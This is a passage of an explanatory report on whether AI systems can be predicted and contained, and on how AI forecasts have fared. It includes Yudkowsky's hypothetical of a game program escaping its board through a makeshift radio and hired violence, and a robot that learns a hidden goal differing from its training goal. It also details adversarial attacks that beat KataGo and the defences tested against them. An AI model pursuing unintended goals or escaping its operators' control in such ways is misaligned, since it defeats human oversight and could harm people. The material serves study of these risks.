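In noughts and crosses, by contrast, greater intelligence gives no advantage against someone who knows the basic strategy, because that person can always force a draw. The grid can be filled in at most 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders, and many of these are rotations or reflections of each other. Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, which allows 3^361, or about 10^172, arrangements. A computer that had examined a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^27.

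Whether an agent can be contained depends on where it can act. A novice can't foresee a chess program's strategies on the board, but knows that the program won't knock the board over. Yudkowsky warns that every game takes place in the real world, which offers far more options. He imagines a noughts-and-crosses program that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

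*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who set out to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. They used a program that repeatedly varied and selected circuit designs. One resulting circuit used the tracks of its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers, although the program contained no information about radios. An agent can therefore surprise people without being more intelligent than they are, if it searches where they wouldn't think to look.

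In the strong form of uncontainability, people wouldn't recognise the winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. Yudkowsky's example is a sketch of an air conditioner shown to someone in the 11th century. That person would understand running cool river water through a house, but not the sketch, because they wouldn't know the physics that explains it. They would still feel the cold air once somebody built and ran the machine. Results that people can't test so easily are harder to judge.

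Some limits apply to any agent. The physicist Michael Nielsen has argued that the laws of physics let people rule out some futures, however intelligent the machines in them are. No amount of intelligence would turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because chemical reactions don't change one element into another. Mathematics also sets limits. Finding one number among a million with yes-or-no questions takes 20 questions in the worst case, since 19 can distinguish only 524,288 possibilities. John Robson proved in 1983 that, under Japanese rules, the time needed for perfect play in Go grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the board, so even a superintelligence could not play perfectly on arbitrarily large boards.

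These limits exclude very little that matters in practice. They allow every invention since the 11th century, and an agent can beat people without perfect play. People may also be wrong about where the limits are, just as people in the 10th century held many mistaken beliefs about what was impossible.

### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) presents the argument as a theorem. He argues that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so he concludes that no person could accurately predict its decisions.

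The proof assumes that being able to predict a decision is as good as being able to make it. A reader questions this in a comment on Arbital's page. In principle, someone could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper and arrive at its exact move. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. At one minute per position, a person would take about 68,000 years to predict one move. That is far too slow for playing chess, but a second computer running the same program could do it in three minutes. A person with such a copy could predict Deep Blue's moves and play as well as it does without understanding any of them. The proof therefore applies only to people without such help, as Arbital's version states explicitly.

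A copy is less useful for predicting a system that acts in the world, because the copy will make the same decisions only if it receives the same inputs. Predicting what a driverless taxi will do tomorrow would also require predicting tomorrow's traffic. Engineers can still run the copy in thousands of simulated situations and see how it usually behaves.

The proof also shows less than Yampolskiy claims. The contradiction arises only if the person predicts every decision correctly. If they are right 99 times in 100, there is no contradiction, and Yampolskiy accepts that predictions can be better than random. Yet he concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This would follow only if safety required knowing the exact decisions, but people would need to know only that everything the system might do is acceptable. For example, a Go program that chooses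 only from a list of legal moves is certain to play a legal move, even though nobody knows which. It is very hard to be sure that a system will act acceptably when nobody can list its options, but the proof doesn't show that this is impossible.

### Outcomes are predictable only if the goal is known

Deep Blue's programmers could be sure it was trying to win because they had written that goal into the program. Developers can't write a goal into a language model this way, because training by reward only makes certain outputs more likely.

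Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this the weak point of Vingean uncertainty. In one of their examples, developers train a robot to find a red square in a labyrinth. It becomes very good at this, and they conclude that it wants to solve labyrinths. Once it is outside and has access to red paint, it paints the ground, because it had learned to prefer red. Both goals lead to the same behaviour in the labyrinth, so the developers couldn't tell from its success there which one it had. A more capable robot would be more likely to achieve its goal, but this is reassuring only if the developers know what that goal is.

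This serious objection suggests that the chess example makes outcomes look easier to forecast than they would be for a general system. Nick Bostrom's reply to Vinge has the same difficulty. He thought people could predict a future run by superintelligent machines from their builders' values, which assumes that the machines would acquire those values.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and suspect that no method could predict whether a highly intelligent system will behave acceptably. They first consider a 2021 result by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, which builds on Alan Turing's halting problem. No program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. An AI could be built to run an arbitrary program and harm people if that program stops. A method for determining whether every AI is safe would therefore have to solve the halting problem, which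 is impossible. But Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that, by the same reasoning, no method can recognise every program that works as a calculator, and people still build reliable calculators. Engineers only need to check the systems they intend to use, and can design them to be easy to check.

Their own argument starts from the claim that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has deliberated, or weighed its reasons. If a simple method could predict whether the system's decisions will be safe, the system could apply the method to itself and know the answer in advance, so they conclude that no such method can exist.

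The argument seems to require too much. Its example of a decision is whether to have pasta or ratatouille for dinner. A cook may be unable to say which she will choose, but she can be very confident that she won't poison her guests. It is possible to know that a decision will fall within acceptable limits without knowing what it will be. She can't be absolutely certain that her guests will be safe, but nobody requires absolute certainty about the safety of bridges or medicines either.

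### A weak player that beats the best program

The Elo formula also assumes that a player who is better against most opponents is better against all of them. This turned out to be false in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could look up which moves KataGo's network favoured in any position, but had no access to the network's parameters.

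Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo searched few or no moves ahead. The researchers blocked the trick with a simple rule and trained another adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. It won 97 per cent of games against KataGo when KataGo was playing well above the level of the best humans. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary won 72 per cent.

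This adversary lost to human amateurs whom KataGo would beat easily. Yet by the Elo formula, its 97 per cent score against KataGo means a lead of about 600 points, which would make it by far the best player in the world. No single rating can describe its strength against both KataGo and people.

KataGo's own forecasts were just as wrong. For most of each lost game it estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, often until one move before it lost the ring. Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the one being predicted, but here a much weaker player surprised a much stronger one.

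People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since beaten several other leading programs the same way.

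KataGo's developers then started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary won none of 50 games against the improved program, but after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 per cent of its games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's continued training on example positions. In the second, a program and its attacker took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. For the third, the researchers built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, in case the usual kind was causing the weakness. The table shows how well an adversary trained against each program did.

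| Program | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on example positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program trained for nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attacks in the table relied on some kind of ring. To a person the variations look almost the same and are equally easy to defend against, but the programs had to learn each one separately. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program trains only against itself, so its opponent always overlooks the same things it does.

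The defences gave some protection. Another new adversary won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round program when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. Stopping any one known attack also took little computing power. Still, a program with years of experience against strong opponents had a weakness that nobody noticed until a computer searched for it. A forecast that the better player will win is therefore reliable only when that player faces opponents like those it has already played.

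The attack on KataGo is weak evidence that people could outwit a superintelligence. Wang and colleagues could play a fixed version of KataGo as often as they liked, and losing had no consequences for them. A system that detected the attack and adapted would be much harder to beat.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can't predict a move like AlphaGo's 37th, but they may be able to learn the idea behind it afterwards. DeepMind researchers tested this in chess with AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that its network had nevertheless developed many of the concepts human players use. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts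 that people did not already have.

AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues compared the lines of play that AlphaZero chose with ones it had considered and rejected. They searched for weights for these numbers that gave the chosen line a higher total score at each step. In a much simplified example, the chosen line leads to a position with the numbers (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and the rejected line to one with (0.2, 0.1, 0.5). The weights (0, 1, 0) give scores of 0.9 and 0.1, so the second number may represent something that AlphaZero was aiming for. The method prefers weights that are mostly zero, which are more likely to isolate a single idea.

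The researchers kept only concepts that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if another AI program improved at the relevant positions after seeing examples of it, and new if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human players' games.

In one example, AlphaZero is playing White, and its queen and rooks are ready to attack the black king. Most players would use a rook to capture a pawn or piece on that side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank and slowly regroups on the other side. This plan takes pressure off the black king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

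In an experiment reported in the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, four of the world's top grandmasters, including former and current world champions, tried to find the best moves in chess positions that illustrated concepts AlphaZero used. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions with the same concepts, where they chose its moves more often than before. The preprint called such knowledge "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

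That is a little too general. Only four grandmasters took part, and some of their improvement could be due to practice with this type of puzzle. More importantly, the researchers had discarded every concept that they couldn't teach to another program, so the experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. It does show that people can learn some of what they fail to foresee once they see examples. The grandmasters also had good reason to trust AlphaZero, because its strength was beyond doubt.

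Go players have had ten years to learn from programs, without such a method. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how strongly the fates of different groups of stones depended on each other. When this dependence is high, a single move can affect several fights. The dependence rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled close to the level seen in a strong Go program's play.

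AlphaGo can't be the whole explanation, because the rise began around 2008, when programs still lost to professionals. But given the timing of the peak, professionals probably learned something from the new programs. Such positions are still harder for professionals than for programs. In games that were still undecided, the professionals' error rate rose steadily through the late middle game as the fights accumulated, while the rate for a group of tournament programs stayed low.

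## How forecasts of AI abilities have fared

AlphaGo already existed when people tried to guess its moves. Forecasting the abilities of a system that nobody has built yet is a different task, and enough of these forecasts have now reached their target dates to check how accurate they were.

### Competition problems

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. The best model at the time could solve about 7 per cent of them. The forecasters expected a score of about 13 per cent by 30 June 2022 and thought it would take until 2025 to reach about 50 per cent. The actual score on 30 June 2022 was 50.3 per cent.

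Luck partly explains the size of the forecasters' error. Google published the winning model, Minerva, on the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the forecasters would have scored far better with no better understanding.

Extending the existing trend gave a badly wrong forecast of the score. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), who created the benchmark, calculated in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40 per cent if accuracy kept rising with size as it had so far. Minerva passed that score with 5.4 × 10^11. The calculation allowed only for changes in model size, but Google had also trained Minerva further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, let it write out its reasoning, and taken the most common answer from many attempts. Without that last step, Minerva scored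 about 34 per cent.

The other three forecasts were closer. Models also did better than expected on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, scoring 67.5 per cent when the forecast was 57. Image classifiers did worse than expected on a test of how well they withstand deliberately altered pictures, scoring under 67 per cent when the forecast was 70. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that two of the four results fell outside the ranges the forecasters had considered 90 per cent likely. If those ranges had been right and the questions independent, the chance of two or more such misses would have been about 5 per cent.

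### A 2 per cent chance of Olympiad gold

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a larger test, a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. One question was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did so in July 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42. The table shows the probabilities that each group had given to this result and to the scores that models reached on three benchmarks by mid-2025. One of these benchmarks, QuALITY, tests the understanding of long texts.

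| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

A single surprise is weak evidence against a forecaster, because an event with a probability of 2.3 per cent should happen about once in 43 times. Here all four forecasts missed in the same direction. The same progress in language models lay behind all four misses, so they aren't independent, but they are still hard to attribute to chance. The experts did better on every row, though their forecasts were still too low on average.

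Even people who spent much of their time thinking about AI's future were surprised. In early 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano published their probabilities for the same Olympiad result. Christiano, who expected AI to progress smoothly, gave it 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky, who expected sudden jumps, gave it at least 16 per cent.

By 2022 the forecasters had a recent warning, because Minerva had exceeded the earlier forecast. FRI now surveys a standing panel of experts, and in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) it concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

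### Forecasts that came too early

Despite these cases, moving every AI forecast several years earlier would have been a mistake for most of the field's history, because forecasts were often too early already. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would do better within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals are still hiring them. Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. When Tesla began to carry paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, it had a handful of cars, each with an employee on board.

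Such examples are easy to collect because people remember the famous mistakes. A survey with fixed questions is a fairer test. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do particular tasks, and reported the answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The median forecast was about ten years for writing a high-school history essay that would get a good grade, and under six for folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant. Language models could write the essay by 2023, about three years earlier than forecast. The best robots could fold clothes by 2025, about three years after the forecast date, but only slowly.

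So the same people underestimated AI's progress with text and overestimated its progress with robots' manual skills. This fits the shortage of training data for robots described earlier. It also fits Hinton's forecast about hospitals and Musk's about public roads, where a good test score is only the first requirement.

Forecasts can also move later without any obvious setback. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first "weakly general" AI moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, although models improved a great deal in those eleven months. By 26 July it stood at 23 August 2028. The question requires one system to do four things, including winning a particular kind of Turing test, from a contest that no longer takes place, and learning the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The date therefore depends partly on when somebody runs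 the tests, so a later date need not mean that forecasters have become more pessimistic about AI.

### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Some properties of AI systems are very predictable. Researchers have found that a language model's average error falls along a smooth curve as the model and its training data grow. Such a curve is called a scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this one:

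L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the average error per token (−ln of the correct token's probability), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the average error that even a perfect model would make, because text is not fully predictable. Later researchers who refitted the data got somewhat different constants but a curve of the same shape.

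With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives an error of 1.94. With ten times as many of each, which takes about a hundred times the computing, it gives 1.81. The typical probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from 14 to 16 per cent. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same error, falls from 6.9 to 6.1. According to the AI blogger thezvi, OpenAI recently published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a measure of progress.

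Developers can forecast a model's perplexity well. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing. But buyers care about which tasks a model can do, and forecasters can't work that out for a larger model from a fall in perplexity from 6.9 to 6.1.

Long tasks make the difficulty plain. If a task has 50 steps, each of which has to be right, and the model's mistakes are independent, its chance of success is the accuracy per step to the fiftieth power:

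| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 60% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

A model that improves from 80 to 90 per cent accuracy on each step of a long task has halved its errors, but it still fails the whole task almost every time. At 99 per cent, it succeeds more often than not. Someone who tracked only finished tasks would see no progress for years and then a sudden improvement.

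Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected such jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters got almost no three-digit additions right, but accuracy rose steeply from that size up.

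Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) countered in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. An addition usually counts as right only if every digit is right, so it works like the 50-step task. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the GPT-3 models improved gradually. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. By choosing a strict enough rule, they even produced "emergent" abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported any.

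This convincingly explains many of the curves, but it is less useful for predicting future abilities, because all-or-nothing scoring is often the kind that matters. Lean rejects a proof with one wrong line, and a ten-digit code with one wrong digit won't open a lock. Partial credit helps forecasters only if they know beforehand which partial score to track and how many steps the real task has.

Later work has given some support to both sides. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that on some tests, models of every size do no better than guessing until their average error falls below a threshold, even with gradual scoring. Schaeffer and other colleagues (2024) found that scores on multiple-choice tests depend on how much probability a model gives to the wrong options. That probability is hard to extrapolate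 even when the probability of the right answer rises smoothly.

The most useful result for forecasters is probably in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) by Snell, Wallace and colleagues. They found that if they trained small models specifically on a task, the sudden jump in performance came at a smaller model size. In some cases they could use this to predict when ordinary models would make the jump, from models trained with as little as about a quarter of the computing. At the growth in hardware and spending that Genewein and colleagues estimate, computing increases fourfold in about a year, so the method gives at most about a year's warning, and only for tasks that someone has thought of testing.

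Trends in performance can even reverse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a test in which the model has to judge whether a bet was sensible, regardless of its outcome. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, because they tended to call a bet foolish if it had lost, but GPT-4 got almost every case right.

### METR's task horizon

If accuracy on long tasks is what changes suddenly, it may help to measure length directly. METR does this with its time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, and not how long the model works on it. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, for which it has measured or estimated human times, and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

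chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the horizon, which is the value of t at which the chance of success is one half, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

Most jobs require success more than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025, but it reached 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 15 minutes, which corresponds to a b of about 1. With the same b, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80 per cent of the time on four-hour tasks, but 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of ten minutes or less.

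| Model | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (March 2026) | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which is small compared with a rise of more than two hundredfold.

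The trend can be checked against later models. In its first paper, in March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. Extending that trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour would have given about 3.6 hours a year or so later, but Mythos Preview had at least 16. METR did note in the paper that growth since 2024 looked faster. *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, and the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since estimated about four months.

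The choice between these rates makes a large difference. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings. Starting from March 2026, that would take until January 2027 at 89 days per doubling, spring 2027 at four months, and early 2028 at 196 days, the average since 2019.

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. A model that completes nearly all of them could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200, and one or two lucky results on the longest tasks can shift the estimate greatly. Adding longer tasks would fix this, but METR has to measure how long each one takes a skilled person, and paying engineers for weeks of work to calibrate a single task is expensive.

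The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions, requirements that don't change partway through and, usually, automatic scoring. A month-long horizon in METR's sense would not make a model as useful as an employee hired for a month, who also has to find out what the client wants.

### Current dates for AGI

Shane Legg, now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, gives a 65 per cent probability that "minimal AGI", a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, will exist before 2028. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, expects AGI in two to three years and sets a higher standard, which includes the inventiveness of great scientists. FRI's panel is far more cautious, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 for the experts.

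| Forecaster | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | A system with the typical person's cognitive abilities | 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes four set tests | August 2028 |
| Hassabis | A system with all human cognitive abilities | In two to three years |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI, which must also assemble a model car | October 2032 |
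| FRI's superforecasters | Better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2047 |
| FRI's experts | The same | 2050 |

Much of the spread comes from the different definitions in the middle column. Matching the typical person is much easier than beating most professionals at their own jobs, so a forecaster could consistently expect Legg's AGI in 2027 and FRI's decades later.

The figure of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median probability that most of the panel will agree it has arrived by then is 80 per cent. Multiplying medians is only a rough guide, but it gives a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so the date by which the panel thinks AGI more likely than not is later than 2050.

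Small changes in a survey question can move the forecast by decades. When Grace and her colleagues repeated their survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. It gave the same chance that machines could fully take over every occupation by 2116. If machines did every task better, they could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers don't have a settled date in mind.

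Legg was already giving 2028 as his average estimate in 2011, when most researchers thought it absurd. In 2025, Hassabis said five to ten years. Both work for a company that gains if investors believe them. FRI's panel has less at stake, but it has underestimated progress on benchmarks. That is a reason to expect its date to be too late, though not a strong one, because "every mainly non-physical job" is a far harder test than MATH, and forecasts about whole occupations have tended to come true late.

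### The cryptography announcements

Around the start of December 2026, AI companies and the US government announced advances in breaking cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that people have been confusing two separate sets of findings.

On 30 November, Anthropic published the first set, four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Three independent researchers interviewed for NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) said the most prominent result is an attack that is possible in theory but completely impractical. One reviewer still called it a theoretical surprise. AI clearly had a large part in the work. Anthropic said it found the results using unreleased Claude models, and the cryptography researcher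 Nadim Kobeissi, who read them before publication, wrote that the result "seems to have been entirely discovered by prompting Claude", as quoted in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption*.

The second set is secret. On 2 December the NSA, the American intelligence agency responsible for codes, and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". They added that there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that, in a separate release the same day, the NSA called the discoveries, along with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". This is compatible with the joint announcement, which described the present, because the NSA's warning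 concerns the years it takes to replace old systems.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that they were the source. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet "while testing unreleased models". The weaknesses don't affect the new standards that the government wants everyone to adopt. Both companies now plan to switch their own systems to them in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

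Neither company has disclosed how much of the work the models did. "While testing" could equally describe a model that found a weakness by itself or an expert who used one as an assistant. The companies have also withheld their methods, and the government has not named the systems concerned, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. On 3 December, experts cited in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The later confirmation doesn't contradict them, because a mathematical weakness can be real even if an attack that uses it is far from practical.

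On 7 October Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, warned that advances in mathematics could break a widely used signature method before quantum computers do, in the worst case within months. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, cited AI-accelerated mathematics as a key reason for concern, according to The Block's *'Don't rush anything'* (2026). He also saw a good chance that lattice methods would take "serious hits" within two years. Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the exchange Coinbase, replied that there was "no evidence whatsoever" for Drake's warning, as quoted in The Block's *Crypto industry split over Justin Drake's AI warning* (2026).

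Lindell was right about the public evidence, and Drake's view of where events were heading looks better in hindsight. It is less clear that Drake made a successful forecast, because he gave no probability and "could, in the worst case" is compatible with almost any outcome. Whether his specific worry came true is still secret. The companies say only that they found the weaknesses "in recent months", so they may have known about them before he wrote. Buterin's forecast about lattices has until 2028 to come true, and the published attack doesn't fulfil it because it doesn't affect the keys people use.

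The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a more definite forecast on 25 November. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, he wrote that the companies were almost certainly sitting on "one or more bombshells" and predicted that some of the algorithms would break systems in use. But NPR reports that specialists had learned of the lattice result after a workshop in mid-November, so by then such a forecast required good information more than foresight. A public hint had come in July, when Anthropic reported that Claude had found mathematical flaws in cryptographic algorithms.

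A forecasting tournament could have tested this properly by asking in 2025 for the probability that an AI company would report such a weakness by the end of 2026. But somebody would have had to think of the ability first to write that question. thezvi argues that anyone who predicts AI will do only a certain list of things is starting from a bad premise. Steinhardt and FRI could measure how badly people forecast AI's mathematical abilities because the benchmarks and the Olympiad already existed, but there are no forecasts to score for an ability nobody has listed.

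## Judging work beyond the judge's ability: a gravity paper produced with GPT-6 Astra

Anyone can score a forecast once its date has passed, but finished work is harder to judge when nobody knows the right answer. AI systems now help produce a good deal of such work.

On 25 November 2026 a physicist at Stanford who also works for OpenAI posted *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026), an 83-page preprint that proposes a quantum theory of gravity. He writes that he developed several of the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens. That is around 300 million words, or about ten years of full-time reading. OpenAI's chief executive and its president both shared the preprint, and journalists soon asked in headlines whether AI had solved quantum gravity.

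### What the preprint claims

General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime, while quantum mechanics describes matter and the other forces. Physicists can combine the two approximately by treating small ripples in spacetime as particles called gravitons. But when they calculate graviton collisions more precisely, some terms become infinite, and the usual methods for removing infinities fail.

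Chandrasekaran starts from a causal diamond, the region that light from one event can reach and from which light can still reach a second, later event. If the events happen in the same place two seconds apart, the diamond is 600,000 kilometres across at its widest. He first solves the equations that restrict the gravitational field on the diamond's boundary and then applies quantum mechanics to whatever remains free to vary. This way he doesn't have to assume a fixed background spacetime.

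One of his checks concerns a pair of gravitons that appear and then annihilate each other. He adds up the contributions from all wavelengths:

1/(2s²) · Σ e^(−2ik/s) / k²

The sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with higher k for shorter wavelengths. The number s is the area of the diamond's edge divided by 4Għ, where G is the strength of gravity and ħ is the basic constant of quantum mechanics. Since e^(−2ik/s) always has size 1, the sum can't be larger than 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64. Physicists usually expand such expressions in powers of G before summing over k. The exponential then becomes 1 − 2ik/s + …, and its second term turns 1/k² into 1/k. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the expansion introduces an infinity that wasn't in the original expression.

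A student could verify this in a few minutes. But Chandrasekaran chose the exponential factor himself when he set up the annihilation, so the example shows only that an infinity can come from the order of the steps. It is not a calculation of the collisions that cause the trouble. His general argument that such sums are finite relies on total probability staying at 100 per cent. Every valid quantum theory has this property, so the argument works only if his construction is a valid quantum theory.

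He also derives the entropy of a black hole, which measures how many microscopic states it could be in. For a large black hole of fixed mass, his result is:

entropy = s + (106/45) · ln s

Here s is calculated from the area of the black hole's horizon. The first term is the formula that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found in the 1970s, and the second agrees with a correction that Ashoke Sen had calculated by a different method. For a black hole as heavy as the Sun, s is about 10^77 and the correction is about 418, a difference so small that nobody has any prospect of measuring it.

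### How physicists received it

Oppenheim (2026), a physicist at University College London, responded a day later in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* He considers Chandrasekaran a serious colleague but says the preprint "doesn't even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity". The preprint turns the quantities of a classical theory into quantum operators, an approach that stalled in the 1980s when physicists applied it directly to the geometry of spacetime.

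One of the old problems is the order of multiplication. In classical physics, position times momentum (xp) equals momentum times position (px). In quantum mechanics, xp − px = iħ, so a classical expression such as x²p² can become several operators, which may lead to different theories. Chandrasekaran uses a standard rule for choosing the order, but nothing guarantees that nature follows it. Oppenheim also warns that a theory built this way may not reproduce general relativity at large scales. The preprint partly addresses this by deriving Einstein's equations, with a first quantum correction, for states that closely resemble a classical spacetime.

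iXBT.com's *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) summarises a review by another critic, who objects that the preprint treats a central symmetry of general relativity, that physical laws don't depend on the choice of coordinates, as an axiom. The critic finds no proof that a consistent theory satisfying all the axioms exists. If none does, everything derived from them is worthless, because contradictory assumptions, such as that a whole number is both even and odd, can be used to prove anything.

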